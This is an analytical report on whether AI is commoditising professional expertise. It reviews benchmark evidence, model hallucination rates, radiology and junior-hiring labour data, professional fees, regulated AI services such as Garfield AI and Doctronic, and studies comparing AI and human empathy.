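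Newer models still guess, and some do so far more than others. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates cover only the facts a model doesn't know, so a model that knows 80 of 100 facts and guesses at 59% of the other 20 gives about 12 wrong answers. Those 12 matter a lot to a professional because they look just like the 80 correct ones. The low rates for the two Gemini models suggest that developers can reduce the problem considerably, and software that checks whether a cited judgment exists could catch some of the remaining errors.

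### Work that a computer can check

AI has gone furthest beyond experts in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge, himself an expert, guided the approach, but no expert had proved the hypothesis without AI.

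Models seem to do less well at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

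This is a small test in one young field, and the experts often disagree. Still, the contrast matters for Mallard's claim, because professionals sell both types of work. Software can verify a tax calculation, but deciding whether to settle a lawsuit or operate on a frail patient is closer to choosing between proposals, since the adviser seldom learns how the other choice would have turned out. That also makes it harder to train an AI on such decisions, or to prove that it makes them better than a person does.

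### Results by kind of task

Mallard's standard was that an algorithm should be statistically better than a human. On the evidence so far, AI meets that standard for some kinds of work but not others.

| Kind of task | AI compared with professionals | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that a computer can check | Ahead | The Riemann hypothesis |
| Diagnosis from records or difficult published cases | Ahead of the doctors tested, mostly generalists | Nori and colleagues; the Boston emergency-room study |
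| Reading breast scans | Radiologists with AI ahead of radiologists without it | Gommers and colleagues |
| Interviewing patients and planning their care | About level, but behind on practicality and cost | Brodeur and colleagues |
| Single documents with clear instructions | Level or ahead on many tasks | Patwardhan and colleagues; Vals AI |
| Long assignments across many files | Unreliable in January 2026, with no professionals tested alongside | Vidgen and colleagues |
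| Judging research proposals | Behind | Baig, Joren and Benton |
| A whole case, from first meeting to outcome | Untested | None |

The strong version of Mallard's claim depends most on the last row. Evidence for that row will be hard to get, because a trial of AI treating patients or advising clients with no professional in charge would conflict with the licensing laws that protect the professions.

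## Has better performance displaced professionals?

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Hinton's forecast, unlike Mallard's, had a deadline, which has now passed.

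The sociologists Mignot and Schultz (2022), in *Radiologie*, revisited the forecast six years later and found a shortage of radiologists. About 200 AI products were approved in Europe and more than 200 in the United States, but only about 30% of American radiologists had ever used one. In 2021, more than 60% of the products approved in Europe had no scientific publication supporting them.

Radiologists had also taken charge of the tools. In a survey published in 2021, 38% of European practitioners saw AI as a threat to their work, and their professional bodies responded by setting out which tasks it should do and how companies should build and test it. Several manufacturers then began saying that their software wouldn't replace anyone. They needed radiologists to evaluate the software and to give them access to the images that train it. So radiologists were helping to train the software,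 as Mallard expects professionals to do, but largely on terms they had set.

The latest American figures look even worse for Hinton's forecast. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, a July 2026 Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez, cites the economist Christoph Herpfer's estimate that the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 vacancies, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The pay figure is the hardest to reconcile with Mallard's expectation that diagnosis would lose its price.

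Several things explain the growth. Americans are getting older and more of them have health insurance, so they have more scans. The public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible for a diagnosis that AI missed. Herpfer adds that radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and that they spend more time on this work when AI shortens the reading.

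Curtis Langlotz of Stanford points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software for detecting abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which of its findings are false. Hospitals are still buying AI, but the market-data company MedScout found that they want it to add capacity during the shortage rather than to replace radiologists, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

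As in the example of the 100 lawyers, growing demand can absorb only so much saved time. If AI cut a radiologist's time per scan by 20%, hospitals would need 37.5% more scans to employ 10% more radiologists. If it cut the time by 90%, they would need eleven times as many scans. Radiology has not seen a cut anywhere near 90%. The big Swedish screening trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it is unclear whether AI alone has met Hinton's condition. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work alongside AI.

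### Fewer openings for beginners

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month using records from ADP, a payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so mass displacement had not begun.

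Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly responded. Employers cut back mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing those they had.

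The pattern is similar in Germany. The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, reports in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) that employment of people starting their careers is falling in occupations highly exposed to AI while total employment holds steady.

The largest estimate for white-collar work comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research and policy groups. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. According to the paper, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". The 1.5 million estimate assumes that the earlier growth would have continued. White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, a figure that doesn't depend on this assumption, while the rest of the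 economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the analysis included graduates who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. This is compatible with graduates finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, since those who can't get in may take jobs in other fields.

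Figures on recruitment into the professions are older and less complete. Britain's big accounting firms cut their graduate intakes in 2024, with KPMG reducing its intake by roughly 30%. In France, Apec, the employment agency for managers and professionals, counted about 8% fewer hires of such staff in 2024 than in 2023, and linked the fall to economic and political uncertainty.

### Whether AI is the cause

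If Mallard is right, one would expect junior hiring to fall. Beginners do the research, first drafts and routine checks that AI now does well, and a firm that needs fewer beginners can leave posts empty, which is cheaper and less painful than dismissing people.

But a firm does the same thing when it faces high interest rates or hired too many people during the pandemic. The Burning Glass researchers name both as possible contributors to the gap they found. Whatever the cause, young people suffer most because they are the ones looking for a first job.

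Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these rival explanations. The gap for young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remained when they excluded technology firms and allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more to assist their own work. Interest rates don't obviously explain that difference. But the gap shrinks after an adjustment for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. The three economists present their results as early signs and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

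A better test is to find out which firms actually use AI. Denmark's records are good enough for this, but two studies there reached different conclusions.

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including legal professionals and accountants, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the tools arrived. By December 2024, average earnings and hours had not changed by more than 2%, and no occupation showed a significant effect. Young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but it hadn't fallen more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This suggests a cause other than AI, unless firms that weren't using AI were already hiring fewer young people because they expected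 to use it.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, compares employment at surveyed firms with the path each firm was on in 2021 and 2022. Relative to firms that didn't use AI, those that first used it in 2023 were about 6% below their path after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but didn't change wages. The gap was widest in occupations exposed to AI, where employment fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

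The later end date probably explains part of the disagreement, since the gap nearly doubled after the period Humlum and Vestergaard covered. The studies also define adoption differently. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, because an owner who wants to stay small may buy AI for that reason. Of the job losses associated with an industry's exposure to AI, they attribute only about a quarter to firms adopting it. The rest occur because more exposed industries contain more firms that are shrinking anyway. Total Danish employment has barely changed, which the bank's governor Signe Krogstrup took to mean that workers had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

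AI has probably caused some of the fall in junior hiring, but nobody knows how much. Even if it had caused all of it, that would only partly match Mallard's forecast, because the people losing out so far are beginners rather than experts.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a shorter account of the American payroll study, suggests that the reason is the kind of knowledge an occupation relies on. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment has risen in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. Mallard's description of expertise as information processing fits codified knowledge well. His doctor's 70 cents pays for both kinds, and tacit knowledge may keep its price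 for longer.

Senior professionals' experience may become more expensive for a while. If firms stop hiring juniors, fewer people will gain that experience, and those who already have it will face less competition. This would last only while AI could not learn directly from their work.

### Fees and permission to practise

Price is the most direct test of whether expertise is becoming a commodity. In *IA et travail*, a French think-tank note, Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot (2026) argue that AI is making average professional output cheap. They say that first drafts, standard summaries and generic memos are no longer scarce, and that clients who used to pay for hours of work now pay someone to check a machine's output. They expect strong experts to keep their value and people who made their living from slow or needlessly complicated procedures to lose theirs. This claim is narrower and more plausible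 than Mallard's, but they offer no price data to support it.

Lawyers' hourly rates can rise while the price of their work falls. A lawyer who spends ten hours on a contract at €200 an hour charges €2,000. If AI cuts the work to four hours and she doubles her rate to €400, the client pays €1,600, a fifth less. American law firms raised their rates by about 7% in 2025, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute, and clients still paid for about 90% of legal work by the hour. These figures show that firms have kept their pricing power and still bill mostly by the hour, but not what a given contract or lawsuit now costs.

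KPMG's international organisation pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on savings from AI, and the audit fee fell by about 14%, from $416,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025, the Financial Times reported in February 2026. Few clients could bargain like that, because few know as well as KPMG what an audit costs to produce. If Mallard's assistants gave ordinary clients the same knowledge, more fees might fall.

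Prices have fallen much further where a regulator has let AI provide the service. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. A polite reminder to the debtor costs £2. The client approves each step, the system is not allowed to propose case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work. Garfield AI sells legal expertise at a commodity price, but much of its work may be new, since hardly anyone would hire a solicitor to chase a £300 invoice.

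Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a trial with the company Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, at $4 each, without a doctor approving every one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the trial excludes riskier medicines such as opioid painkillers. The software takes on only a small part of the job, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. But Mallard expected doctors to keep the right to prescribe, and in Utah software has started to take over that role before replacing their expertise.

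### Employees and the self-employed

Mallard's prediction about salaried employment has fared worse than his prediction about expertise. INSEE, the French statistics office, classed about 87% of people in work as employees in 2024. The other 13% were self-employed, up from around 12% in 2018, when *Disruption* came out. At that rate, the self-employed share would still be below a fifth in 2050. Many of the newer self-employed work under the simplified micro-entrepreneur scheme, often alongside another job, and are not the sought-after specialists Mallard describes. Average earnings under the scheme are well below €1,000 a month. AI could still speed up the move to self-employment. The drop in hiring at small Danish firms would fit that, but Bonin and colleagues found that those firms recruited fewer people, not that former employees came back as freelancers.

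### Whether empathy is safe

Mallard's advice to compete on empathy and attention depends on people being better at these than machines, or at least on clients continuing to think so.

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers and colleagues, 2023) tested the first assumption. The researchers took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on a public Reddit forum, had ChatGPT answer them too, and asked health professionals to rate the replies without knowing who had written them. The raters preferred the chatbot's reply 79% of the time. They judged 45% of its replies empathetic or very empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. The raters weren't the patients, however, and the doctors were volunteers who wrote about 50 words on average, while ChatGPT wrote about 210, so part of the difference may be due to effort. Doctors with many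 messages to answer would still be at a disadvantage, because the software doesn't run short of time.

Later studies mostly agree. Howcroft and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 comparisons of chatbots and health professionals, and 13 of them favoured the chatbots on empathy. Nearly all the comparisons used written text, so they are weak evidence about how well doctors comfort patients in person. But they do undermine Mallard's advice for written replies. Kind wording may be easier to automate than diagnosis, and a professional who relies on kind wording is competing where AI is already strong.

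The results change when people are told who wrote the reply. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation and then sent them a reply from a person or an AI, sometimes with a false label. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but any reply made them feel less heard if they believed it came from an AI. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) also found that people rated AI-written replies as more supportive when they thought a human had written them. Some participants chose to wait for a human's reply when they could have had an AI's at once.

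These studies support part of the advice. People seem to value knowing that somebody spent time on them, which software can't offer however well it writes. "Attention" is therefore the better half of Mallard's formula, but professionals can't scale it up because they have limited hours to divide among clients. Nobody in these experiments paid for a human reply. People's willingness to wait for one suggests that they would give up something for it, but doesn't show whether they would pay the 90 cents that Mallard's doctor would need to keep charging a euro.

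The preference for humans also has limits. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025), people rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which were which. If that holds outside experiments, some clients will willingly take reassurance from a machine, and the 20 cents for the human relationship is also at risk.

Professionals who plan to let AI handle the expertise while they provide the warmth face a further difficulty. Reis and colleagues (2024) showed about 2,300 people identical medical advice and varied only the stated author. People rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they thought it came from AI, or from a doctor working with AI, than when they thought it came from a doctor alone. A doctor who follows Mallard's advice and tells patients she uses AI may therefore seem colder to them than one who doesn't use it,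 even if both say the same thing.
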